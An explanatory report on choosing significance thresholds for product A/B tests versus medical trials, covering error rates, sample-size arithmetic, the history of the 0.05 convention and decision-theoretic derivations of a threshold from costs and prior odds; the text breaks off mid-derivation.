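# Significance thresholds in product A/B tests and medical trials, and the case for p = 0.2

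## What a significance threshold controls

A significance threshold is a rule for deciding when to act on a noisy result. An online shop can test whether a new checkout page sells more than the old one by showing each page to a random half of its visitors, which is called an A/B test. A medical researcher can test whether a drug relieves pain by giving it to a random half of the patients in a trial. Luck alone would make the two groups differ a little in either experiment. So the experimenter computes a p-value, which is how often luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and acts only if it falls below a threshold chosen beforehand. Companies and medical researchers have usually set that threshold at 0.05 or lower. Some practitioners and economists want a much looser threshold, such as 0.2, for cheap, reversible product changes.

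The software engineer Erik Bernhardsson made the case for leniency in 2014, in *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)*. He wrote that "user metrics optimization is not a drug trial". A drug that works is worth a great deal, but the harm from one that fails and causes hallucinations (his example) is even greater, and a company may evaluate a hundred drugs before one seems to work. A team that tests a bigger sign-up button risks ending up with the wrong button and some extra code to maintain. Bernhardsson also thought that most product ideas have a good chance of working, even before testing. He concluded that even a team that ignores confidence intervals and is too impatient to wait is probably better off testing than not.

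Bernhardsson did not name a threshold, but Trencseni (2019) wrote in *A/B tests* that 0.1 or even 0.2 is probably fine for a startup, since no lives are at stake.

Others draw the same contrast with medicine but reach a different conclusion. *From Power Calculations to P-Values* (Silge, 2017) describes how the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow first ran its tests to such strict standards that they took too long and were mostly inconclusive. "We're not curing cancer here, right?!" Silge wrote, but the company still settled on the usual 0.05. She argued that a looser threshold would risk repeated changes that improved nothing and used up developers' time. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) also disputes that launching a useless feature does little harm, because a particular team has to ship it. The good odds are also in doubt, since about two thirds of promising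 ideas at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft failed to improve the metrics they were meant to improve, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020).

### How the two kinds of experiment work

In an A/B test, software randomly assigns each user to the current product (A, the control) or the changed one (B, the treatment). The company then compares the groups on a primary metric such as conversion, the share of visitors who buy. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything except the version they see, including traits nobody recorded, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change.

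A randomised medical trial uses the same reasoning. In the standard design, described in *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020), investigators randomly assign patients to the drug or to a placebo that looks and even tastes the same. Neither the patients nor the staff know who has which. At the end, the investigators compare the two groups on an outcome such as pain, rated from 0 to 10.

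Product tests and medical trials differ in size and duration. Kohavi and colleagues report that experiments at Bing, Google and LinkedIn commonly include over a million users and produce final results after one or two weeks, and that the platform can automatically abort a clearly harmful change during the test. A confirmatory trial of a pain drug typically enrols 300 to 800 patients and almost never treats them for longer than three months, although patients may go on to take the drug for years.

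### Two ways to be wrong

If 5.00% of a shop's 69,000 visitors buy on the old page and 5.15% of another 69,000 buy on the new one, the p-value is about 0.2. This means that if the two pages were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, in about one test in five. Statisticians call the assumption of no difference the null hypothesis.

The significance level, or alpha, is the threshold against which the experimenter judges the p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the experimenter fixes alpha when designing the test, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data. Alpha is therefore also an error rate. An experimenter who uses 0.05 will declare an effect in 5% of the tests in which there is none. Technology companies check this with A/A tests, in which both groups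 get the same product. About 5% of these tests should be significant at 0.05, and a markedly different share suggests a fault in the testing system.

A type I error, or false positive, is declaring an effect where none exists. It becomes a false adoption when the company launches the change or doctors start to use the drug. A type II error, or false negative, is finding no effect when the new option does help, which leads to a missed improvement. Power is the chance of detecting a true effect of a stated size, so a test with 80% power to detect a 5% lift will find such a lift four times in five. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) notes that 80% is the common target for A/B tests. Most medical trials aim for between 80% and 90%.

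Alpha is the chance of a significant result when a change has no effect, and power is the chance of one when the change is a real improvement. With a fixed number of users, lowering the rate of false positives raises the rate of missed improvements, and vice versa.

A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction as extreme, while a one-sided test counts only those that favour the new option. A one-sided test is the natural choice for a launch decision. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives an example in which the null hypothesis is that the new feature's lift is zero or less, so a type I error means launching a feature that doesn't improve conversion. A company that runs two-sided tests at 0.05 but launches only winners will launch 2.5% of the changes that have no effect, because the other half of the false positives look like losses. In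 the same way, a two-sided threshold of 0.2 is equivalent to a one-sided threshold of 0.1. A proposal to use p = 0.2 is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the test. In this report, p = 0.2 is two-sided unless stated otherwise.

These error rates hold only if the experimenter follows the plan. An analyst who checks the results every day and stops at the first good one, or who picks the winning metric afterwards, will get false positives at a rate higher than alpha. Schultzberg calculates that testing eight independent metrics at 0.05 gives about a 34% chance of at least one false positive. At 0.2, the same formula gives 83%. A team that uses 0.2 therefore has more reason to choose its metric in advance, as Bernhardsson also told his readers to do.

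### What p = 0.2 does not mean

A p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no effect, so it can't also be the probability that there is no effect. A p-value of 0.2 therefore does not mean that a change has an 80% chance of working. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association, states that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true.

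An A/A test compares two identical versions, so the chance that the "new" one is better is zero, yet one such test in five will give a p-value of 0.2 or less. Now suppose that the shop repairs a buy button that did not respond on some phones, and a small test gives p = 0.2. The repair almost certainly helps. The same p-value supports different conclusions in the two cases because of what the experimenter knew before the test.

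The misreading is common among people who sell and run these tests. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found it in the documentation of the testing vendor Optimizely, which told customers that a 90% significance threshold means a 10% error rate. Trencseni makes the same mistake when he describes a level of 0.2 as "being wrong 20% of the time". The 20% applies to changes that have no effect. The share of a company's launches that are mistakes (the false positive risk) also depends on how many of its ideas were good, and can be well above or below 20%. This matters for the dispute because a manager may accept 0.2 in the belief that four launches in five will be real improvements, which the threshold does not guarantee.

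### What a looser level buys

The gain from a looser significance level can be calculated exactly. Let each group have *n* users, let σ² be the variance of the metric across users, and let δ be the smallest true difference the experimenter wants to detect. The observed difference between the groups then has a standard error (the typical size of its random variation) of σ√(2/*n*).

The test declares an effect when the observed difference exceeds *z*(alpha) standard errors. For a two-sided level of 0.05 that multiplier is 1.96, and for 0.20 it is 1.28. If the true difference is δ, the observed ones scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. That 0.84 is *z*(power). To get 80% power the experimenter makes the two points coincide, so that δ equals *z*(alpha) + *z*(power) standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

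*n* = 2σ² (*z*(alpha) + *z*(power))² / δ²

With 80% power, the squared term in the sample-size formula is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, at a significance level of 0.05, and (1.28 + 0.84)², or about 4.51, at 0.20. A test at 0.20 therefore needs 43% fewer users, regardless of the metric or effect size.

Suppose a shop has 5% conversion and wants to detect a 5% relative lift, from 5.00% to 5.25%. The variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and δ is 0.0025, so the formula gives about 119,000 visitors per group at 0.05 and about 69,000 at 0.20. If the shop instead keeps 119,000 visitors per group and raises alpha to 0.20, power rises from 80% to about 94%, so it misses about one in sixteen real lifts of this size instead of one in five.

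| Two-sided level | Chance of launching a change with no effect | Visitors per group for 80% power | Power with 119,000 visitors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 119,000 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 94,000 | 88% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 69,000 | 94% |

The threshold in the middle row is already common in some places. *Beyond Normality* (2025) notes that online platforms often choose a relatively large alpha to gain sensitivity, and it uses 0.1 itself.

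For a small site, a looser threshold mostly saves time. In *A/B Testing* (2013), Mark Needham described a website with so little traffic that each test took six weeks, which limited it to eight tests a year. If his team was using a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, a threshold of 0.20 would have shortened each test to about three and a half weeks and allowed fifteen a year. The same arithmetic applies to medical trials. Dworkin and colleagues calculate that a trial of a drug as effective as a typical antidepressant, whose average benefit over placebo is 0.3 standard deviations, needs 175 patients per group at 0.05 and 80% power. At 0.20 and the same power, it would need about 100.

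The required sample size depends more on the size of the effect to be detected than on alpha. Because δ is squared in the formula, a shop that wants to detect a lift half as large needs four times as many visitors, about 477,000 per group. It could also reduce its sample by the same 43% without changing alpha by planning for a lift of 6.6% instead of 5%, if it is willing to miss more of the smaller lifts.

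At the looser level, the shop launches four times as many of the changes that do nothing, as the table's second column shows. But it still rarely launches a seriously harmful one. With 69,000 visitors per group and a level of 0.20, a change that truly cuts conversion by 5% would pass as a winner about once in 3,000 tests, and one that cuts it by 1% would pass about 4% of the time. So on the metric the shop measures, nearly all the additional mistakes are changes that have no effect or cause small losses, which supports Bernhardsson's remark that a feature can't be horrible if the metrics aren't tanking.

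That reassurance applies less well to drugs, because much of the harm they do falls on outcomes other than the one tested. Dworkin and colleagues point out that a trial with enough patients to show pain relief often has too few to show a difference in side effects. The threshold for pain relief limits how often patients take on risks, known and unknown, without any benefit, but it doesn't screen out dangerous drugs. Adopting a useless drug is therefore worse than adopting a useless button, even if both passed at the same p-value.

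Trencseni built a toy model that shows how much the best alpha depends on such costs. He supposed that one experiment in four finds a real improvement worth $100,000, that each launch costs $25,000, and that a looser alpha allows more experiments per year. Under these assumptions, a high alpha earned more than an alpha of 0.05. He then changed only the costs. When he added a charge of $10,000 for running each experiment, 0.05 became the best choice. When he instead assumed that half the false positives do $50,000 of damage each, 0.10 was narrowly the best. With both changes, 0.05 was best again, and a startup using 0.20 would have lost money.

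Dworkin and colleagues call the 5% convention arbitrary and say that, in principle, the consequences of a false positive should determine the level. Trencseni's answer also changed with the cost of running a test, which suggests that those consequences are not the only factor that should set alpha.

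## Evidence for believing and evidence for acting

Suppose an online shop shows a blue buy button to 119,000 visitors and a green one to another 119,000. Conversion is 5.00% with blue and 5.14% with green, and the two-sided p-value is 0.12. Suppose also that researchers give a new heart drug to 3,000 patients and a placebo to another 3,000. Over the next year, 300 patients on the placebo have a heart attack, against 265 on the drug, and the two-sided p-value is again 0.12. Few people would object if the shop switched to green, but many would if doctors began to prescribe the drug. The p-values are the same, so the reason for treating the cases differently must be something else.

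It helps to ask separately how strong the evidence is, what to believe, and what to do.

The evidence is equally strong for the button and the drug. One measure of its strength is the probability of the result if the new option had an effect, divided by the probability if it had none. This ratio is highest when the true effect equals the observed one, and it is then e^(*z*²/2), where *z* is the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. A two-sided p of 0.12 corresponds to a *z* of 1.555, so the ratio is at most about 3.35.

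What to believe also depends on the prior. Kohavi and colleagues described large technology companies where roughly a third of ideas succeeded. If the same is true of the shop, the odds that green is better were 1 to 2 before the test and are at most 3.35 to 2 after it, or 63%. If only one heart drug in ten works at this stage (an invented figure), the odds rise from 1 to 9 to at most 3.35 to 9, or 27%. Both calculations assume that an option that doesn't work has no effect at all.

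The decision also depends on the consequences. Even if the two probabilities were equal, the shop could change its button back tomorrow, whereas the drug might cause bleeding or displace a better treatment. But doing nothing is also more serious in medicine. If the drug works as well as it seemed to, withholding it would mean about 35 more heart attacks for every 3,000 patients. So high stakes alone don't determine whether the drug needs a stricter threshold than the button.

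### Brewing, judging and research

In 1904, William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness in Dublin who published under the name Student, was writing a report on how the brewery could apply the theory of errors to its work. None of his books stated what odds were enough to establish a conclusion, so he suggested asking an outside mathematician. By the following year he had his own answer. He wrote to the statistician Karl Pearson that the degree of certainty "must depend on the pecuniary advantage to be gained" by following the result, compared with any extra cost of the new method and the cost of each experiment.

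Gosset's rule lets the shop switch to green on weak evidence, because a green button costs no more than a blue one. But the rule also justifies paying for more certainty when another trial is cheap and a lot of money depends on the decision. In 1923 Gosset estimated that improved varieties of barley were earning Ireland at least £250,000 a year, while some 25 years of experiments had cost at most £40,000.

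The theory behind alpha and power also left the choice of threshold open. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Egon Pearson (1933) doubted that a test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They instead sought "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep a person from being wrong too often in the long run. A shop that launches every winner at a two-sided 0.20 follows such a rule. This limits how often the shop launches useless changes, but the shop still doesn't know whether the green button is one of them.

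Neyman and Pearson compared balancing the two errors to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict a prisoner. They wrote that whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, the danger from released criminals, and current ethical views. They said mathematics could be used to control and minimise the risks, but the balance "must be left to the investigator".

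Ronald Fisher, whose textbooks had popularised the 0.05 level, thought this way of thinking belonged in commerce. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a few items from a batch to decide whether to keep or return the whole batch. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction* (1955), Fisher objected to treating significance tests in research as "some kind of acceptance procedure". The buyer knows what a bad batch would cost, but a scientist adds to public knowledge, which many people will use for many purposes, and Fisher denied that anyone could put a value on all the consequences.

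Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, replied that the idea of assigning a loss to faulty judgments went back to Laplace and Gauss, but this did not settle whose losses a scientist should use. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, traced part of the trouble to two meanings of "decision". In acceptance sampling, a decision is an action, such as returning a batch. When a researcher "decides" to reject a hypothesis, the word describes a reading of the evidence. The shop's choice of button is a decision in the first sense, so Fisher's objection has little force against it.

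Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, argued that Fisher's approach and Neyman and Pearson's are complementary in their main practical aspects, despite their philosophical differences.

### Tukey on conclusions and decisions

The statistician John Tukey distinguished conclusions from decisions and wanted room for both. He did so in a 1955 dinner talk, which he published in 1960 as *Conclusions vs Decisions*. Lakens (2022) summarises it in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*. For Tukey, making a decision means to "decide to act for the present as if" something were true. People can do this while very uncertain, and can even act as if two incompatible things were true. Lakens gives the example of someone who buys a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also takes out life insurance in case he dies tomorrow.

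A conclusion is a statement that people accept "unless and until unusually strong evidence to the contrary arises". Scientists reach it without considering the consequences and add it to a body of knowledge that others build on. Tukey therefore wanted low error rates for conclusions, and Lakens cites the conventional alphas of 5% and 1% as examples.

Tukey's view of decisions goes much further than a proposal to replace 0.05 with 0.2. *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving* (Esarey, 2013) quotes him as saying that when nothing is to be concluded, "there is no need to control the probability of error". A gamble only has to make money on average. Someone who bets £1 at even odds on heads, with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, will lose 40% of the bets but still gain 20p per bet on average. By this reasoning, a shop that only has to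 choose a button has no more reason to use a threshold of 0.2 than one of 0.05. It needs to know whether the expected gain exceeds the cost of switching.

Tukey argued that scientists need conclusions to communicate with each other. In the early days of the Royal Society, they could almost meet in one room and agree on what to do, but they no longer can. A scientist learns little from hearing that someone else, with different evidence and in a different situation, decided to act as if a hypothesis were true. Similarly, a second shop learns little from hearing that the first one switched to green, because the first may already have had green packaging or a manager who liked the colour.

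Esarey doubts that evidence for believing can be separated so clearly from evidence for acting, because the same calculation serves both purposes and choosing a procedure for reaching conclusions is itself a decision. He would define a conclusion as a hypothesis that an overwhelming majority of the scientific community would accept on the available evidence, even though its members apply different standards. Neither result at p = 0.12 would qualify, because a reader with ordinary standards could reasonably reject it.

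Lakens, who finds the distinction more useful, points out that scientists also act on weak evidence. A researcher with plenty of other good ideas may abandon one after a single study with 80% power finds nothing, without worrying about the one-in-five risk of missing a real effect. A product team with a long list of ideas is in much the same position. So the distinction applies within science too, because scientists make many decisions on the way to a conclusion.

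### Can scientists leave the costs out?

If conclusions ignore consequences, as Tukey wanted, it is unclear how anyone could choose an error rate for them. The philosopher Richard Rudner had already argued that nobody could do so without a value judgment. The argument in Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, has four premises:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work as a scientist.
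2. Evidence never verifies a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong the evidence must be depends on how serious, in an ethical sense, a mistake would be.

It follows that scientists make value judgments as part of their work. Earlier writers had pointed out that values influence which problems a scientist studies, but their opponents could answer that this choice comes before the science begins. Rudner argued that the scientific method itself requires value judgments.

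He compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would demand far more confidence about the drug. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question.

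Rudner argued that, in statistics, the value judgment lies in choosing a significance level. He described a 5% level as being wrong one time in twenty, the same mistake Trencseni made about 0.2. His argument still holds, because it requires only that the level controls some risk of error and that someone must choose how much of that risk to accept.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He considered the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. The same evidence might justify giving it to monkeys but not to children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will serve either the vet or the physician badly. Adopting the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because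 it will be too strict for every less serious use. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let each user weigh the consequences.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a certain probability has accepted another hypothesis, that this probability is right. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that his view had serious, perhaps fatal, difficulties. It required a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and it bore no resemblance to ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

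Later philosophers questioned whether a scientist can report a probability without making value judgments. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes how philosophers had tried to keep values out of the stage at which scientists justify their claims, and how several writers of the 1950s and 1960s noticed that this could not completely succeed. Her own work revived the term "inductive risk", the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In a 2000 paper she argued that this risk arises well before scientists reach a final conclusion. Her examples included studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as cancer will produce more false positives, and one who ignores them will miss more real tumours.

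The heart trial would involve similar choices. A committee would have to decide whether each doubtful episode of chest pain was a heart attack. If it counted ten fewer heart attacks in the drug group and left the placebo group's count unchanged, the p-value would fall from 0.12 to 0.045. A committee that doesn't know who received the drug can't favour one group, but it still has to choose how strict to be. Similarly, the shop would have to decide which visitors are bots. Douglas held that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can't take the place of evidence.

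Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She extends the argument beyond accepting and rejecting hypotheses to the other forms in which advisers must communicate their results. A product analyst whose dashboard offers only "winner", "loser" and "inconclusive" has a similar problem, because a manager will treat a result marked "winner" differently from one marked "inconclusive".

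Jeffrey's objection remains strong when a single verdict has to serve many users, and Douglas's examples don't remove it. The objection matters more when a result has more uses. Jeffrey conceded that in industrial quality control the intended action is usually clear from the context. The same is true of the button test, since one company runs it, makes the choice and bears most of the loss if the choice is wrong. The drug result would serve a regulator, hospitals, and doctors whose patients face very different risks of a heart attack. Those doctors need an estimate of the benefit and its uncertainty much more than they need one investigator's opinion that the evidence was sufficient.

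### A fixed threshold or a justified one

The same disagreement returned in 2018, when two large groups of researchers proposed different replacements for the 0.05 convention. In *Redefine Statistical Significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues proposed a default of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, with results between 0.005 and 0.05 called suggestive. In *Justify Your Alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues asked researchers to drop the default, choose an alpha before collecting data, and explain the choice.

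Benjamin and colleagues argued that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. By the measure that gave 3.35 for the button, the ratio is at most 6.8 for a two-sided p of 0.05 and at most 51 for 0.005. These are upper limits because the measure assumes that the true effect is exactly the observed one. Benjamin and colleagues used more conservative measures, which put the ratio at about 3 for 0.05 and between 14 and 26 for 0.005. But at 80% power, a threshold of 0.005 requires about 70% more participants than one of 0.05. To detect a rise in conversion from 5.00% to 5.25%, the shop would need about 202,000 visitors per group at 0.005, nearly three times the 69,000 it needs at 0.20.

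Lakens and colleagues objected to requiring larger studies from everyone. They argued that these would leave less money and time for other work, including attempts to replicate earlier findings, and that the right balance between false positives and false negatives varies between studies.

The proposals don't conflict on how to act. Benjamin and colleagues said they were proposing a standard for evidence, not for policy action. A shop could accept 0.005 as the threshold for discoveries and still switch to a green button at p = 0.12. It could also satisfy Lakens and colleagues by writing down in advance that it will act at 0.20 because the button is easy to change and the test would otherwise take too long.

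They still disagree about claims. A laboratory might justify an alpha of 0.20 by its own small budget and then announce a discovery. Its readers don't share that budget, and Jeffrey's vaccine example suggests that they shouldn't have to share its tolerance for error. This is a good reason for a common, demanding standard when a claim is meant for everyone. It doesn't show that 0.005 is the right number, since choosing any standard still means deciding how many real discoveries to miss in order to avoid false ones. Explaining the choice is useful in either case, but an organisation's own costs justify its actions better than they justify what it tells others is true.

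### Recording a launch

A company that launches the green button at p = 0.12 should therefore record the test result and the decision rule, not a finding that green buttons sell more. The record should show that conversion was 0.14 percentage points higher in the test, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.32 points, and that the company launched green under a two-sided threshold of 0.20. The interval includes both a small loss and a useful gain. The record should also give the reason for accepting weak evidence, so that a later reader can tell whether the reason applies to another case.

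The wording affects what people do next. A designer who reads "green sells more" may use green throughout the company's app and cite the test as proof. But the original decision was reasonable only because it was cheap, and the redesign would be expensive. If the company tests a hundred changes that have no effect, it will launch about ten of them at this threshold. These changes may do little harm where they are, but if people draw false rules about design from them, many later decisions can suffer.

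A record of a decision is also easier to revise than a conclusion. If the shop repeats the test with the same number of visitors and blue wins by the same margin, the two results cancel out, leaving no evidence in favour of green. But somebody who had accepted as a conclusion, in Tukey's sense, that green was better would hold on to that claim until unusually strong evidence appeared against it, even though the first result was too weak to establish it.

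The action is much harder to separate from the claim with the heart drug. A regulator could allow doctors to use the drug while stating that nobody yet knows whether it works. But doctors can't tell whether the drug prevented a heart attack in any one patient, so they have to rely on what others have concluded. If doctors and patients take approval to mean that the drug works, a regulator that approved it at p = 0.12 would in effect be announcing a finding that the trial had not established.

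## Deriving a threshold from costs, prior odds and noise

Neyman and Pearson left the balance between false positives and missed effects to the investigator. Investigators can calculate that balance if they can say how much harm each error does, how often similar ideas succeed and how noisy the test is. The answer also depends on which effects are possible. In the simplest model, an idea either has a known benefit or does nothing. A more realistic model allows good and bad effects of all sizes, and a large mistake does more harm than a small one.

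### When an idea either works or does nothing

Suppose a shop's new checkout page either raises conversion by a known amount or has no effect. Let *d* be that amount divided by the standard error of the test, and let *z* be the observed difference, also in standard errors. Then *z* scatters around *d* if the page works and around zero if it doesn't.

A false adoption costs the shop whatever it spends on launching and maintaining the page. A missed improvement costs it the value of the lift, minus the spending it avoided. The shop should launch when

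(probability that the page works) × (cost of a missed improvement) > (probability of no effect) × (cost of a false adoption)

Both probabilities take the test result into account. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the page works after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the same measure of evidence that was applied to the green button. So the shop should launch when the likelihood ratio exceeds

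*k* = (odds of no effect before the test) × (cost of a false adoption / cost of a missed improvement)

For normally distributed estimates, the likelihood ratio is e^(*dz* − *d*²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for *z* gives the cutoff:

*z* = *d*/2 + ln(*k*)/*d*

Minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates gives the same kind of rule without requiring probabilities for the hypotheses. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) derives a likelihood-ratio cutoff this way and presents it as a compromise between Bayesian and non-Bayesian testing.

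The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the cost ratio at which a given threshold is best. A test with 80% power at a two-sided level of 0.05 has a *d* of 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84). The last two columns of the table show the ratio for each level, as the cost of a false adoption divided by the cost of a missed improvement.

| Level | Cutoff for *z* | Implied *k* | Cost ratio if 20% of ideas work | Cost ratio if 50% work |
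|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 0.025 (two-sided 0.05) | 1.96 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Two-sided 0.20 (one-sided 0.10) | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| One-sided 0.20 (two-sided 0.40) | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

If half of a team's ideas work, the conventional level makes sense only if a false adoption costs nearly five times as much as a missed improvement. If one idea in five works, it makes sense when the two errors cost about the same, so the convention is less extreme for a team with a poor record. A two-sided 0.20 makes sense if a missed improvement costs 1.4 times as much as a false adoption when half of the ideas work, and 5.6 times as much when one in five works. For a one-sided 0.20, the ratios are 4.8 and 19.

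A shop can compare these ratios with its own accounts. If 20% of its ideas work, a two-sided threshold of 0.20 is right when a real improvement is worth about 6.6 times its launch cost, and 0.05 is right when it is worth 1.8 times that cost. So a shop can justify a loose threshold for changes that are cheap to launch, even when most of them fail.

Trencseni's toy model provides another example. The odds of no effect are 3 to 1, a false adoption costs $25,000 and a missed improvement costs $75,000, so *k* is exactly 1. At a *d* of 2.8 the best two-sided level is 0.16. If half the useless launches also do $50,000 of damage, *k* doubles and the best level falls to 0.10. (Trencseni's own calculation also counted the extra tests that a looser level allows.)

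If launching costs nothing and a useless page does no harm, *k* is zero and the shop should launch every new page without testing it. But real changes can also reduce sales, a possibility the two-outcome model leaves out.

*Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* (Habibzadeh, 2024) applies a version of this model to medicine. It assumes that half of treatments work and that a false positive is four times as serious as a false negative. The factor of four comes from the convention of tolerating 5% false positives and 20% false negatives. But the ratio of the error rates doesn't show how serious one error is relative to the other. At the best cutoff, a small shift adds as much harm through one error as it removes through the other, and this balance depends on how fast the error rates change, not on how large they are. The same conventional design can imply that a false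 positive is 4.8 times as serious as a false negative or 1.2 times, depending on the share of treatments that work.

Under these assumptions, a trial with groups of 100 and 70 patients testing for an effect of half a standard deviation should use a two-sided significance level of 0.025. Habibzadeh then calculated a level for each of 22,500 trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. At those levels, 21.8% of the trials were significant, compared with 28.5% at 0.05, and none of the trials that were not significant at 0.05 became significant.

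The calculated level becomes extremely strict in large trials, reaching about one in 90 million with 1,000 patients in each group. A drug that improved the outcome by 0.25 standard deviations in such a trial would fail, even though the result would be more than five standard errors above zero and the benefit nearly as large as a typical antidepressant's. A doctor would sensibly conclude that the drug has a modest benefit, but the model allows only an effect of 0.5 or none, and 0.25 is halfway between them.

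### When gains and losses grow with the effect

*A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) analyses a model without this defect. A company that launches a change gains its true effect, which may be negative, and a company that doesn't launch gains nothing, so launching a slightly harmful change is only a small mistake.

Suppose that the true effects of a team's ideas follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *t*, which is the prior. A test estimates each effect with standard error *s*. After the test, the expected effect is a weighted average of the observed effect and the prior mean:

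(*t*² × observed effect + *s*² × *m*) / (*t*² + *s*²)

The noisier the test, the more weight the prior mean receives. If adoption is free, the team should launch whenever this average is positive. Solving for the observed effect and dividing by *s* gives the rule:

*z* > −(*m*/*t*)(*s*/*t*)

If the average idea has no effect, *m* is zero and so is the cutoff, however noisy the test. The team should launch every change that does better than the old version in the test, which corresponds to a one-sided threshold of 0.5. When gains and losses are equally likely beforehand, even a tiny observed gain makes a true gain more likely than a true loss of the same size. Waiting for 0.05 therefore lowers the team's expected gain.

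Most teams should expect their average idea to do some harm. If only 20% of a team's ideas help, and the effects are normally distributed, the mean effect is 0.84 standard deviations below zero, so *m*/*t* is −0.84. The best threshold then depends on the noise, as the table shows. The table also shows what share of the most it could earn the team would get by using a conventional level or p = 0.2.

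| Noise of the test | Cutoff for *z* | Best one-sided threshold | Earned at two-sided 0.05 | Earned at two-sided 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* is half of *t* | 0.42 | 0.34 | 61% | 84% |
| *s* equals *t* | 0.84 | 0.20 | 48% | 87% |
| *s* is twice *t* | 1.68 | 0.046 | 87% | 42% |

In the middle row, the best one-sided threshold equals the success rate. This holds for any success rate when the noise equals the spread of true effects, so a team can use its success rate as a quick first estimate of the threshold. In the bottom row, p = 0.2 is much worse than 0.05, but even the best threshold earns only about an eighth as much per test as in the middle row.

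The test of the green button found a gain of 0.14 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09 points. If the true effects of the shop's ideas also have a standard deviation of 0.09 points, and 20% of them help, the button's expected gain is about 0.03 points. The shop should launch it, but should expect less than a quarter of the gain measured in the test. An idea with a result exactly at the cutoff would have an equal chance of helping or hurting.

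Adoption costs raise the cutoff. If launching a change costs as much as a lift of *a* would earn, the expected effect must exceed *a* rather than zero. When *s* equals *t*, this adds 2*a*/*t* to the cutoff. For this shop, the best two-sided level is 0.20 if a launch costs as much as 0.02 points of conversion would earn, and 0.05 if it costs as much as 0.05 points would earn (a relative lift of 1%). A new colour costs far less than that, but a feature that engineers must maintain for years may cost that much or more.

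The same calculation applies to the heart drug, whose trial found 35 fewer heart attacks per 3,000 patients, with a standard error of about 22.5. If one such drug in ten works, and the drugs' true effects have a standard deviation equal to that standard error, the expected benefit is about three fewer heart attacks per 3,000 patients. The assumed prior is pessimistic, because it implies that most failed drugs cause heart attacks, when many probably do nothing. The drug would still pass if adoption were free, but a little extra bleeding or a high price would outweigh so small a benefit. On these figures, the main reason to treat the drug more strictly than the button is its adoption cost. A regulator should include in that cost any side effects that the trial was too small to measure.

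A team can use this approach and keep p-values. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any prior, and any way of valuing effects in which larger effects are worth more, some p-value threshold gives the same decisions as the full calculation. But the threshold changes with the size of the test. When *m* is negative, larger tests have looser thresholds, so Sudijono and colleagues warn that individual experimenters will want more users than is best for the programme.

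### Why noise can raise one threshold and lower the other

Noisier tests call for stricter levels in the model with effects of all sizes, but they can call for looser ones in the two-outcome model. The reason is easier to see in percentage points than in standard errors. If δ is the only possible improvement in the two-outcome model, the shop should launch when the observed effect exceeds

δ/2 + *s*² ln(*k*)/δ

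In the model with effects of all sizes, it should launch when the observed effect exceeds

−*m* *s*²/*t*²

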